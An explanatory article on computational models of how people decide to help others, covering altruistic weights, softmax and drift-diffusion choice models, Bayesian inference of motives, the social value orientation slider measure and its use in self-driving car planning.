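# Computational models of how people decide to help others

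## What a model of helping specifies

A computational model of helping is a set of equations that predicts whether one person will help another from features of the situation, such as what one needs and what the other would give up by helping. Economists developed many of the standard forms around the turn of the century to explain how people divide money in experiments. Psychologists and neuroscientists have since extended them to physical effort, everyday favours and the way people judge one another's generosity. The approach is appealing because it replaces loose words such as "kind", "selfish" and "too busy" with numbers that researchers can estimate from behaviour. Rival explanations of the same act then lead to different predictions.

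Suppose a stranger drops a bag of shopping, and a passer-by has a few seconds to stop or walk on. To predict the choice, a modeller has to specify five things: what the stranger wants, how much it is worth to the stranger, what the passer-by would lose by stopping, how much the passer-by weighs a gain to the stranger against a gain of their own, and the rule that turns these quantities into an action.

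Zwirner and Raihani (2020), in *Neighbourhood wealth, not urbanicity, predicts prosociality towards strangers*, staged something close to this 398 times in British cities and towns. An experimenter dropped a handful of cards about five metres in front of an empty-handed pedestrian. 21.4% of pedestrians helped when the experimenter only looked at them, and 47.1% helped when the experimenter also asked for help. Explaining the difference means deciding which of the five quantities the request changed.

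### The utility of helping

The simplest formula is

U = own reward + w × other's reward − cost

Reward is what an outcome is worth to a person, and cost is what the action takes from whoever performs it. Utility, U, is the balance of rewards and costs on which the helper bases the decision. The altruistic weight, w, is how much the helper values one unit of the other person's reward relative to one unit of their own. Someone with w = 0 is indifferent to the other person's gain, someone with w = 1 values it as much as their own, and someone with a negative w would give something up to see the other person lose. Much of the literature, including the University of California, San Diego dissertation *Understanding the representation and dynamics of welfare tradeoff ratios*, calls w a welfare tradeoff ratio.

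Suppose the quick return of the shopping is worth 5 units to the stranger, and stopping costs the passer-by 1 unit of time and bother. The passer-by isn't paid, so their own reward is 0. With w = 0.3, stopping has a utility of 0 + 0.3 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. Walking on has a utility of 0, so stopping is better. With w = 0.1, stopping has a utility of −0.5, so walking on is better. The two options are equal at w = 0.2, which is the cost divided by the stranger's reward. If the passer-by with w = 0.3 has a train to catch and stopping costs 3, the utility of stopping falls to −1.5 and they walk on, although they care about the stranger as much as before.

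The cost of helping includes effort and opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the helper could have been doing. *Humans are more prosocial in poor foraging environments* reports models that include a term for opportunity cost and were fitted to the choices of 510 people.

The weight is a property of a pair of people more than of one person. Quillien, Tooby and Cosmides (2023), in *Rational inferences about social valuation*, give the example of a lift to the airport at six in the morning, which one might offer a friend but not an acquaintance. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, which draws on video recordings from eight cultures, found that small requests at home among people who know each other, such as for a utensil, mostly succeed. Familiarity may be part of the reason, but passing a utensil also takes very little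 effort, so a high success rate does not by itself imply a high w.

In the formula, the other's reward depends on what the stranger wants. If the passer-by thinks help has a 0.6 chance of being welcome, and unwelcome help is worth nothing, the expected reward drops from 5 to 3. At w = 0.3, the utility of stopping is then −0.1. A request removes the doubt and restores the utility to 0.5. So the jump that Zwirner and Raihani found might have happened without pedestrians caring any more than before. But a modeller could just as well assume that people dislike refusing someone face to face, which makes walking on less attractive. Another of their experiments fits both accounts. People posted 54.7% of the stamped, addressed letters that the experimenters left on the pavement, and 55.7% of those left on car windscreens with a note asking the finder to post them. A stamped letter shows that its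 owner wants it posted even without a note, and ignoring a note doesn't involve refusing anyone in person.

### From utility to choice, and back to the weight

People are less consistent than these sums. The same person stops on Monday and hurries past on Thursday with no obvious difference between the days. Modellers usually handle this with the softmax choice rule, a formula that makes better options more likely but not certain. When the alternative to helping has a utility of 0, the rule is

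P(help) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βU))

Here β, the inverse temperature, sets how closely choices follow utility. Some papers use the temperature, τ, which is 1/β. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) explains that choices are completely random when β is 0, and that the chooser always takes the better option when β is infinite. With β = 2, the passer-by with w = 0.3 stops for the shopping 73% of the time, and the one with w = 0.1 stops 27% of the time.

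A researcher can't observe w directly, but can compare candidate values by how probable each makes a person's record of choices. The table compares them for three invented occasions, with β = 2. Each entry is the probability of the choice the person made.

| What happened | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other's reward 5, cost 1: helped | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Other's reward 2, cost 1: did not help | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
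| Other's reward 8, cost 2: helped | 0.08 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| All three (product) | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

Of these three values, 0.3 fits the record best. Maximum-likelihood fitting makes the same comparison on a larger scale, using an algorithm to search all values of w and β together for the pair that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice, the software adds the logarithms of the probabilities, because a long product of small probabilities rounds to zero.

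Fitting a model always produces estimates of its weights, but they may mean little. Researchers usually check this with parameter recovery, in which they simulate choosers with known weights, fit the model to the simulated choices, and see whether the estimates match the known weights. Wilson and Collins regard even a successful recovery as a best case, since the process that generates real behaviour is probably far more complicated than the model.

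Parameter recovery often fails because two parameters can have the same effect on choices. For a passer-by with w = 0.2 who also gets 0.5 units of satisfaction from helping, the utility of picking up the shopping is 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 − 1 = 0.5. It is the same for someone with w = 0.3 and no such satisfaction. Researchers can't distinguish these two people by observing more choices about bags worth 5, but they can by using bags worth 10, because the utilities are then 1.5 and 2.

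Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) designed the experiments in *Inferring Hidden Motives* around this difficulty. They used the dictator game, in which one person alone decides how to split money or points with another. In the classic version the total is fixed, so as long as the dictator is ahead, every unit given away narrows the gap between the two players, and generosity looks just like inequality aversion, a dislike of that gap. Stanley and colleagues instead offered a choice between two allocations and drew all four payoffs at random from 1 to 5, which makes 625 possible games. Most choosers put a reliably positive weight on a stranger's payoff but weighted their own about nine times as heavily, which gives a w of roughly 0.11. This w is not quite an exchange rate, because their utility function has seven parameters, including separate terms for inequality and an exponent on the payoffs.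 Choices also determine only the ratios between weights. Doubling every weight while halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the weight on one's own reward can be set to 1 without loss of generality.

Everyday favours have no stated payoffs, so Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs*, derived them from people's ratings. Their 215 participants each read 50 of 100 short scenarios, such as one about a shopper who cannot reach a can of tomato paste on the top shelf, and stated how likely they would be to help. A subset of 140 then rated scenarios for guilt, reputation, effort and other possible motives. A factor analysis reduced twelve of these ratings to two scores, benefit and cost. A weighted sum of the two scores, plus a constant for each person's general readiness to help, predicted the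 stated likelihood of helping better than the constant alone.

This is good evidence that something like a cost-benefit trade-off extends beyond money games, but it is poor evidence about w because the benefit score combines what the recipient gains with what the helper gains in mood and reputation. A person who puts a high weight on benefit might care about the shopper or about feeling good. Participants also said they would help in about 72% of cases, whereas only about a third of the pedestrians in Zwirner and Raihani's card experiment helped. Stated willingness doesn't reliably predict action, although the situations also differ, since Wu and colleagues told participants to assume that the person in need expected help.

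### Reasoning back from an act to a motive

A bystander who watches the passer-by has the researcher's problem with far less data. Bayes' rule is the standard account of how to solve it. The bystander starts with a belief about how much people tend to care, asks how probable the act would be at each level of caring, and shifts belief towards the levels that make the act more probable:

P(w | act) ∝ P(act | w) × P(w)

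P(w) is the belief before the act, P(w | act) is the belief after it, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The middle term comes from the softmax rule. Suppose the bystander starts out thinking the three weights in the table are equally likely. After seeing the person help once, as in the first row, the bystander's beliefs are about 13% for indifference, 37% for mild concern and 50% for intense concern. After all three occasions, they are about 3%, 65% and 31%. A single good deed that takes little sacrifice is evidence against indifference but hardly separates mild concern from intense concern. Most of the evidence that separates those two comes from the refusal in the second row.

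People with opposed motives sometimes make the same choice. Stanley and colleagues had 83 people predict the choices of four computer-controlled characters. When one option gave the character 4 more points and the other player 2 more than the alternative did, a character with w = 1, a selfish one with w = 0 and a competitive one with w = −1 all chose it.

People nonetheless seem to infer weights well from very little. Quillien and colleagues ran two studies with 200 American participants in all. Each participant saw a partner make two choices and then predicted what the same partner would do in others. A partner might pass up $12 so that the participant could have $31. On the basic formula, and ignoring noise, that implies a w of at least 12/31, or about 0.39. Passing up $27 so that the participant could have $30 would take a w of at least 0.9, so it is uncertain whether the same partner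 would do that. Participants' estimates matched those of an ideal observer, a model that applies Bayes' rule optimally given its assumptions about how people make such trade-offs. Participants also reported more anger at partners whose choices implied a lower weight, even when the total payoffs were the same. The money was imaginary and participants knew that a computer had generated the partners, so they were reacting to a pretended slight, but their reactions fit ordinary experience. Quillien and colleagues contrast a woman who grabs your scarf to wipe tomato juice off her face with one who uses it to stop her child's bleeding. The damage to the scarf is the same, but only the first woman seems to give your welfare little weight.

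These participants were judging helpers, whereas Wu and colleagues modelled people deciding whether to help. The equations are so similar that it is easy to mistake evidence about judgement for evidence about conduct. *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues, 2016) proposes that people explain one another's actions as reward weighed against cost. It explicitly describes people's intuitive theory of action, not how people act. The intuitive theory can be wrong in a consistent direction. Stanley and colleagues measured both choices and predictions of those choices in one experiment. Choosers disliked being ahead of the other player more than they disliked being behind, but predictors initially expected the reverse. A model of giving fitted to the predictions would therefore have had the order backwards.

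### What people do, what they should do, and what counts as reward

A descriptive model describes what people do, and a normative model specifies what they should do. The w of 0.11 is a measurement. It doesn't show that a stranger's gain ought to count for a ninth of one's own, just as the behaviour of the pedestrians who walked past the cards doesn't show that walking past was right. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) opens with a passage in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel grants common sense the first word in ethics but not the last. Fitted weights deserve about the same standing. They can inform a normative question, such as whether human helping should guide machines, but they can't settle it alone.

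"Normative" has a second use in this literature. The ideal observer is a normative model of inference, meaning that it gives the best available estimate of how much a partner cares. It does not specify how much the partner should care.

Reward also differs from welfare, if welfare means how well someone's life is going. In dictator games the reward is money or points. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues attach it to states of the world, such as being in a desirable place or having a particular object. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for much more, including achievement, knowledge and liberty, but their equations still represent all of this as a single number for each person. The difference matters when what a person wants in the moment is not what is good for them, which is rare with dropped shopping. But if the stranger is recovering from back surgery and has instructions to practise bending,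 a passer-by who picks up every tin delivers the full 5 units of reward and may do the stranger no good.

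## How a generous choice is made within seconds

The drift-diffusion model describes what happens between seeing the options and choosing one, whereas the softmax rule gives only the probability that someone helps. In the drift-diffusion model, noisy evidence builds up until there is enough of it for one option, which the person then chooses. Because the model predicts response times as well as choices, researchers have used it to ask whether people are quick or slow to choose generously, and whether a generous act always reflects concern for the person who benefits.

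### From a proposal to a decision

*A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications* (Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel, 2015) applied the model to a variant of the dictator game. In a brain scanner, each of 51 men made 180 choices between a proposed pair of payments and a default of $50 each for himself and an anonymous partner. Every proposal gave one person more than $50 and the other less, so each choice was either generous or selfish. The men had four seconds to make each choice.

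In the model, a proposal has a value relative to the default:

V = w_self × change in own money + w_other × change in other's money + w_fair × change in fairness

Fairness is measured as the negative of the gap between the two payments, so it falls as the gap widens. The main 2015 model has no fairness term, but later versions include one. The altruistic weight, w, is w_other divided by w_self.

After a delay for reading the numbers and moving the hand, a running total starts at zero. At every moment it changes by V plus a random amount. One threshold lies above zero and another the same distance below it. The person accepts the proposal if the total reaches the upper threshold first and rejects it if the total reaches the lower one. The thresholds can move towards zero as time passes, which keeps close decisions from taking too long.

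Take a proposal that costs the chooser 5 and gives the other person 20. With weights of 1 and 0.1 and no concern for fairness, V = −5 + 2 = −3, so the total tends to drift down towards rejection. But a run of upward noise will sometimes carry it to acceptance. For fixed thresholds at a distance a from zero, and noise of size s, the probability is

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aV/s²))

This is the softmax rule with β = 2a/s², so the inverse temperature β reflects the chooser's caution relative to the noise. Suppose the drift is −3 units per second, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 units over one second, and the thresholds are 4 units from zero. The chooser accepts 18% of the time and takes 0.85 seconds on average, not counting the initial delay. With thresholds only 2 units away, the average time falls to 0.24 seconds and acceptance rises to 32%, so the chooser gives more often without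 caring more about the other person.

Hutcherson and colleagues fitted the model to half of each man's choices and predicted the other half. Across the men, predicted and observed giving correlated at 0.94, and predicted and observed average response times at 0.96. The model predicted less well which proposals would take a given man longest (an average correlation of 0.53). The men chose generously on 21% of trials (range 0% to 61%). Their average weights were 0.006 for their own money and 0.001 for the partner's, which gives a w of about 0.17. The published weights are rounded, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.27.

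No part of this process is specific to altruism. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* reports that the same drift-diffusion model best explained both moral and perceptual choices.

### Generosity as error

Hutcherson and colleagues claimed in 2015 that many generous choices are mistakes. For a man with a w of 0.17, giving is worthwhile by his own weights only when his partner gains at least about six times what he loses. No proposal could raise the partner's payment by more than about $50, so giving up more than roughly $8 would not be worthwhile for him. He therefore usually values the selfish option more, and when noise leads him to the wrong choice, it is usually the generous one. From the fitted weights, the researchers estimated that 49% of generous choices were errors, compared with 10% of selfish ones.

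They also looked for signs of regret. The men knew that after each choice the computer had a 40% chance of reversing the outcome. If a generous choice was a mistake, the man should be glad to see it reversed. The study examined the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that tracks how good an outcome is. Its response was more positive when generous choices were reversed than when selfish ones were, after accounting for the amounts of money involved. The difference was larger in men whose generous choices the model more often classed as errors (r = 0.43).

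This is suggestive, but someone who gives out of a sense of duty, and then keeps the money through no choice of their own, may be just as relieved as someone who pressed the wrong button. The 49% figure also depends on the model's lack of a fairness term. When a proposal favoured the chooser, the generous response was to reject it and keep the equal split. Someone who dislikes unequal splits would do that deliberately, but the model would attribute some of those refusals to noise. The model fitted less well when a proposal required a sacrifice, and a version whose parameters depended on who came out ahead fitted better. It seems safe to say that some generous choices are mistakes, but it is much less certain that half of them are.

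### Fast generosity, fast selfishness, or attention

Dual-process theories hold that a quick, automatic response comes first and that slower deliberation may then override it. In one version, the automatic response is generous and deliberation leads people to act selfishly, while in another, the automatic response is selfish and people need self-control to be generous. Response times seemed like a good way to decide between the two versions, and in the 2015 data, generous choices took longer than selfish ones (2,300 milliseconds versus 2,131).

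The drift-diffusion model reproduces the difference in speed between generous and selfish choices with a single process. Someone who gives little weight to others (a low w) chooses generously mostly when V is close to zero, so the drift is weak and the running total takes a long time to reach either threshold. The gap should therefore be smaller in more generous people, and it was. In a setting where people give more weight to others, generous choices could even be faster than selfish ones, which might explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Hutcherson and colleagues argue that a difference in speed is poor evidence for dual-process theories, though they don't claim to have refuted them.

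Time pressure is a more direct test, since it should cut deliberation short. In *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice*, Teoh, Yao and colleagues (2020) gave 60 people a similar task, with a limit of 1.5 seconds on half of the trials and 10 seconds on the rest. People chose generously on 36.5% of the hurried trials and 41.1% of the unhurried ones. Two replications, with 65 and 49 people, did not find this drop under time pressure, which on its own would have suggested that fast choices are more selfish. However, the replications did find the same pattern across individuals, in which people who were especially selfish or especially generous under pressure became less so with more time.

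Teoh and colleagues explain this by where people look. Eye-tracking showed that under time pressure people tended to look first at their own payoff, and that this bias was weaker in those with a higher w_other. In their model, an amount counts for less while the person is looking elsewhere. If it counts for 30% of its usual weight, a chooser in the example above who looks at their own loss of 5 has a momentary V of −5 + 0.6 = −4.4. Looking at the other person's gain of 20 makes V −1.5 + 2 = 0.5, which favours giving. When people have plenty of time, they look at both numbers and the effects largely even out, but when they have only a second and a half, the first look can determine the choice.

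The rival explanation was a starting bias, in which the total begins closer to the selfish or the generous response before the person has read anything. On choices not used to fit the models, the attention model's predictions of how each person's generosity would change under pressure correlated at 0.48 with the actual changes. The starting-bias model's predictions correlated at 0.22, which was not reliably above zero.

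A second study, with 200 people online, tested whether the payoff people see first affects their choice. Participants clicked to reveal each payoff, and on some trials the experimenters chose which one they saw first. Under time pressure, seeing their own payoff first more than halved the odds of a generous choice. Without time pressure, the order made no reliable difference. This is the best evidence for the attention account because the experimenters, not the participants' preferences, determined which payoff came first.

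The data count against a general rule that people are generous first or selfish first, and they favour attention as the reason time pressure affects people differently. Fast and slow processes may still play a part. The fitted weights on own money and on fairness rose under time pressure, although those changes didn't explain whose generosity shifted. A participant's own payoff also stayed in the same place on the screen, so looking at it early may have been an automatic habit. Much of the evidence for fast generosity comes from cooperation games, where a player's earnings depend on what others do. Teoh and colleagues suspect that such games draw attention to the other players sooner, but they didn't test this.

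### How far the weights move

Attention also changes when someone asks people to think differently. Tusche and Hutcherson (2018), in *Cognitive regulation alters social and dietary choice by changing attribute representations*, had people choose between proposals and a default of $20 each. In different blocks, they asked participants to respond naturally, to focus on doing the right thing, or to focus on their partner's feelings. Participants made 90 choices under each instruction, and the analysis covers 49 people. The table gives the average weights in thousandths.

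| Instruction | Altruistic choices | w_self | w_other | w_fair | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond naturally | 28.7% | 8.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| Focus on ethics | 49.9% | 7.0 | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.67 |
| Focus on partner | 67.0% | 3.7 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 1.59 |

A one-sentence instruction raised w from about an eighth to well over one. Thinking about ethics mainly raised the weights on the partner's money and on fairness, whereas thinking about the partner also more than halved the weight on one's own money. How to read w depends on the fairness weight, because once the partner is ahead, an extra dollar for them also widens the gap and is therefore worth w_other minus w_fair to the chooser. With the average weights, this value is negative under the natural and ethics instructions and positive only when people focus on the partner. A chooser with the average ethics weights would refuse to profit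 at the partner's expense but would not pay to put the partner ahead.

Participants may have changed their choices to please the experimenters, whose instructions strongly suggested which choices to favor. Tusche and Hutcherson reminded people to follow their own preferences and hid individual choices from the partner, but they acknowledge that they can't rule this out. An average of 16 months later, 36 of the same people did a food task. Those who had become more generous when told to think of their partner also tended to choose more healthily when told to think about health (r = 0.52). That could reflect a general ability to redirect attention or a general willingness to follow instructions, although people's self-reported motivation to comply didn't predict how much their choices changed.

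Generosity also varies with the recipient's merit and need. Bas, Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the two separately in *A neurocomputational account of the link between social perception and social action*. Their 28 participants each made 300 choices involving three partners: one who seemed deserving because of their conduct in an earlier game, one who seemed undeserving, and one they knew nothing about. On each trial, the partner faced a risk of either about 80% or about 20% of having to hold a hand in ice water, and could use the money to lower that risk. Participants had already experienced the ice water themselves. They chose generously on 24% of trials when the partner was undeserving and at low risk, and on 44% when the partner was deserving and at high risk.

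The average weights were 0.97 on the participant's own money, 0.22 on the partner's and 0.35 on fairness, so w was about 0.23. Merit and need both raised the weight on the partner's money and lowered the weight on the participant's own. Merit also raised the weight on fairness, while need lowered it.

The merit result is easier to interpret. A dollar buys a deserving partner no more than an undeserving one, so people must have valued the same gain differently. But a dollar may be worth more to someone who faces a painful ordeal, in which case part of the change belongs in the other's reward rather than in w. The difference in what money could buy was fairly small, since removing an 80% risk cost $8, removing a 20% risk cost $2, and the default already gave the partner $20. With 28 people, the exact size of either effect is uncertain.

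Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tried to change the weight without changing the situation. Hu, Konovalov and Ruff (2023), in *A unified neural account of contextual and individual differences in altruism*, had linked altruism to how closely fast "gamma" rhythms in frontal and parietal areas of the brain are synchronized. To strengthen that synchronization, the 2026 experiment applied weak currents at 72 cycles per second to both areas at once in 44 students. The students made the altruistic choice 16% of the time under this current, 14% under a slower current and 15% under sham stimulation.

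The experimenters fitted a softmax model instead of a drift-diffusion one, using a utility function that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin devised, in which the weight on the other person depends on who is ahead. The weight on the other's money rose from 0.13 to 0.15, and a version in which stimulation also altered β did no better. This is some evidence that the current changed concern for the other person and not merely caution. But the effect on choices was much smaller than that of an instruction, and it was significant only in one-tailed tests, with 95% intervals that included zero. The evidence for a change in the weight is somewhat stronger (p = 0.013 across the three conditions). It is also unclear whether the stimulation changed the brain rhythms as intended, because the experimenters did not record brain activity during it.

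### What a movable weight measures

A fitted w describes how someone weighed their own money against another person's under particular conditions, including the deadline, the instructions, what they looked at and who the recipient was. It can change when those conditions change, so it isn't a fixed measure of how kind the person is.

Teoh and colleagues estimated people's weights while accounting for attention, and these weights predicted who was generous both with and without time pressure. Some people's weights also respond more than others' to the same cue. Bas and colleagues had 25 of their participants judge from photographs whether strangers deserved help, in a session held on average ten months apart from the giving task. Those whose judgements tracked merit more closely also favoured deserving partners more when they gave money (r = 0.51). A person may have a stable rule for how w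 changes with circumstances, more than a stable value of w.

This makes it harder to call a generous choice an error. The 49% estimate treats the weights from people's unprompted choices as their true values and departures from them as noise. But if a reminder to consider the partner's feelings can raise altruistic choices from 29% to 67%, one could equally treat the prompted weights as the true ones and many of the unprompted selfish choices as failures to think about the other person. The model can estimate both sets of weights, but deciding which set reflects what someone really values requires a further argument about the conditions under which people choose well.

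## Social value orientation and its use in self-driving cars

Social value orientation (SVO) is a psychological measure of how a person trades their own payoff against someone else's, expressed as an angle. Psychologists generally treat it as a lasting trait, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which a one-sentence instruction multiplied the weight people gave to others' payoffs. Engineers use the same angle in self-driving cars, both to predict whether another driver will give way and to decide when the car should.

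Picture a graph with the chooser's payoff along the horizontal axis and the other person's up the vertical one. Someone who cares only about their own payoff wants to move straight to the right, at 0°. Someone who cares only about the other person's wants to move straight up, at 90°, and someone who counts both equally aims at 45°. A competitive person, who would pay to widen a lead, aims below the horizontal. A person with angle φ has the utility

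U = cos(φ) × own reward + sin(φ) × other's reward

Dividing both terms by cos(φ) leaves the ranking of options unchanged and gives own reward + tan(φ) × other's reward, so the altruistic weight is w = tan(φ). An angle of 45° means w = 1, and the w of roughly 0.11 that Stanley and colleagues found corresponds to about 6°.

### Six sliders

The usual way to measure the angle is the slider task, which Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011) introduced in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*. Each of its six items shows a line of possible splits of points between the chooser and an anonymous other person, and the chooser marks the split they like best. The lines connect four points, each matching one ideal type: 50 for oneself and 100 for the other (altruistic), 85 each (prosocial), 100 and 50 (individualistic), and 85 and 15 (competitive).

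The table shows the choices of three invented people who never make mistakes, in a version with nine splits on each line. The chooser's own payoff comes first in each pair. Ann has w = 0.11 and Ben has w = 0.5. Cleo has w = 0, but she loses 0.4 units of utility for every point of difference between the two payoffs, whoever is ahead.

| Ends of the line | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85/85 and 85/15 | 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
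| 85/15 and 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 50/100 and 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| 50/100 and 85/15 | 85/15 | 50/100 | 68/58 |
| 100/50 and 50/100 | 100/50 | 100/50 | 100/50 |
| 100/50 and 85/85 | 100/50 | 85/85 | 85/85 |
| Mean | 92.5/55.8 | 84.2/75.8 | 87.2/68.8 |
| Angle | 7.8° | 37.1° | 26.9° |

The score comes from the two means:

φ = arctan[(mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)]

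Subtracting 50 moves the origin to the centre of the circle on which the four ideal points lie. Murphy and colleagues classify people as altruistic if they score above 57.15°, prosocial between 22.45° and 57.15°, individualistic between −12.04° and 22.45°, and competitive below −12.04°. Each boundary is halfway between the closest scores that ideal examples of the two neighbouring types can produce. For example, 22.45° is halfway between the highest score of a pure individualist (7.82°) and the lowest score of someone who always maximises the joint total (37.09°). The boundaries are not round numbers because the six lines cover only part of the circle, and even a perfect altruist scores only 61.39°.

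People's scores are fairly stable over time. When 46 people took the task twice, a week apart, their angles correlated at 0.915 and 89% of them stayed in the same category. Larger studies found lower correlations. In *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, de Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022) tested 495 people from a representative Dutch panel every month for six months, and found correlations of 0.66 or more between any two sessions. Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure*, began with 1,009 American online workers and found rank correlations with their first scores of 0.79 after a week and 0.58 after four years. Behaviour in the dictator game was less stable than these scores. People changed less in whether they considered the other person's payoff than in how much weight they gave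 it.

This is consistent with the experiments in which weights changed. The slider task asks the same questions under the same conditions each time, so people's ranking can stay the same even if a new instruction would shift all their scores. A stable score also doesn't predict behavior very well. Murphy and colleagues had 100 people play a single prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by defecting but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.24.

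The categories are less trustworthy than the angles. Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, gave 8,021 people in 31 countries and regions both the slider task and an older test, the Triple Dominance Measure. The slider task classed 2.7% of them as competitive, while the older test classed 13.7% that way. One reason is that several of the lines don't distinguish competitive people from others. On the line from 100/50 to 50/100, for example, a competitor and an individualist both choose 100/50. Bakker and Dijkstra (2021), in *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, also found that the task sorts random answers into the categories unevenly. Someone who marks the middle of every line scores about 23°, just enough to count as prosocial.

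### Why so many people count as prosocial

According to Liu and colleagues, 50% to 60% of people are typically classified as prosocial. A typical w of 0.11 would instead make most people individualists, like Ann.

Inequality aversion explains part of the difference. Cleo doesn't value the other person's gain for its own sake, yet her score classifies her as prosocial, and w = tan(φ) would give her a w of 0.51. In a dictator-game model with a separate term for the gap between payoffs, that term would account for her generosity and w would be zero. The slider task's six items can't separate the two motives, because a person who always picks the most equal split scores 37.48°, almost the same as Ben, who doesn't mind gaps at all and scores 37.1°.

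Murphy and colleagues therefore wrote nine further items to separate the two motives. Among 79 people who chose prosocially throughout, 54% were closer to pure inequality aversion and 45% to maximising the joint total. The most common single pattern was maximising the total (29%), so inequality aversion can't fully explain their choices.

Some of the rest comes from the design of the task. Ann and Ben differ on only two lines, where giving the other person one point means giving up 0.41 or 0.43 of one's own. Anyone who follows the basic formula without error gives Ann's answers at every w between 0 and 0.41, and Ben's at every w between 0.43 and 1. The task therefore mainly records whether a person's w is above or below about 0.42, and scores in the Dutch panel do cluster near 8° and 35°. This makes w = tan(φ), which is exact in the utility formula, only approximate for a slider score. Ann's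 score converts to 0.14 instead of 0.11, and Ben's to 0.76 instead of 0.5. Frei and colleagues report an average angle of 23.86°, which converts to a w of 0.44, but this is better understood as an average across two groups than as the weight of a typical person.

The stakes were also low. The points were imaginary in the Dutch study, and Frei and colleagues paid 50 cents per 100 points. People may give more freely when the amounts are this small than they would if giving required a real sacrifice.

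### Reading an angle from a moving car

A self-driving car can't ask other drivers to complete the six sliders, so it has to infer their angles from how their cars move. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues gave every driver in a traffic scene the utility formula above. Reward in their model depends on factors such as delay, comfort and distance from other cars. They learned the weight of each factor from recordings of human driving, using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the rewards that would make the observed behaviour sensible.

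Suppose a car is waiting to turn across the path of an oncoming driver. Yielding would delay that driver by 2 seconds and save the waiting car 5. The driver finds yielding worthwhile if 5 × sin(φ) > 2 × cos(φ), that is, if tan(φ) > 0.4, or φ is above about 22°. A driver at 45° therefore brakes, while a driver with a w of 0.11 keeps going.

The self-driving car estimates the other driver's angle from how their car moves. Its software predicts the path the driver would take at each candidate angle, then assigns more probability to the angles whose predictions are close to the actual path. Suppose it predicts that the oncoming car will travel 20 metres in the next moment if the angle is 0° and 12 metres if it is 45°, and the car travels 13. If prediction errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 metres, the observation is about 4.5 times as probable under 45° as under 0°.

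Each driver's best move depends on what the others do, which complicates the predictions. The software looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no driver could do better by changing only their own. It could let each simulated driver revise their plan in response to the others until the plans stop changing, but that can take too long on a road. Schwarting and colleagues instead rewrote the drivers' linked planning problems as a single optimisation that keeps all the safety constraints. The car carries out its own part of the solution and uses the other parts to forecast what the other drivers will do.

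The forecasts were tested on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101. The baseline treated other cars as moving obstacles that stay in their lanes. Compared with it, the mean squared error in predicted position fell by 5% when the model treated merging as a game between selfish drivers, by 18% when each driver had the best fixed angle for that merge, and by 25% when the angle could change along the way. The 25% includes the small gain from modeling merging as a game, so adding changeable angles removed about a fifth of the selfish game's error.

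The self-driving car acted on these estimates only in simulations. In one, it waited to turn left while two egoistic drivers went past, then turned after a third, altruistic driver slowed down and left a gap.

Because the angle can change, it is more useful for prediction but looks much less like a trait. In one recorded merge, the driver in the main lane appeared egoistic at two seconds, more prosocial at five, when they dropped back to open a gap, and egoistic again once the other car was in. Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than the drivers around them. But a merging driver is running out of lane, so someone who looks competitive on the ramp may well look courteous a mile later.

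Haste causes a similar confusion. If the oncoming driver is late for work, so that yielding counts as a loss of 4 seconds, they yield only if their angle is above about 39°. A driver at 30° then keeps going and looks selfish, although they would have yielded if they weren't late. A driver who hasn't seen the waiting car keeps going whatever their angle. *SocialDriveGen* (2025), which describes a system for generating simulated traffic, adds that a single angle can't distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about anyone's safety, from a selfish one. It proposes separate measures of concern for oneself and for others. It also points out that drivers usually don't know where other people are going, so they can realistically show concern only for things they can infer, such as others' safety and comfort.

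The importance of correctly explaining a driver's behavior depends on how the estimate is used. *SocialTraj* (2025) uses an angle for each vehicle in a program that predicts paths, and assumes only that people's preferences stay consistent for a short time. If the program only has to forecast whether a gap will open in the next two seconds, a wrong explanation may do no harm. The explanation becomes important when the self-driving car is about to pull out, because a selfish driver who has seen it may be ready to adjust, while a distracted one may not react at all.

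The estimate is also uninformative when the cars barely interact. Schwarting and colleagues simulated a driver whose true angle was 80°. The estimate was inaccurate and very uncertain while the cars were apart, settled on the right value as they competed for the same space, and drifted away from it after the merge. A sensible planner would treat the angle as unknown until the cars are competing for space.

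### Choosing the car's own angle

An estimate of another driver's angle can be right or wrong, even when the angle is hard to estimate. The car's own angle, however, has to be chosen by someone, and data on human drivers are not enough on their own to determine what it should be.

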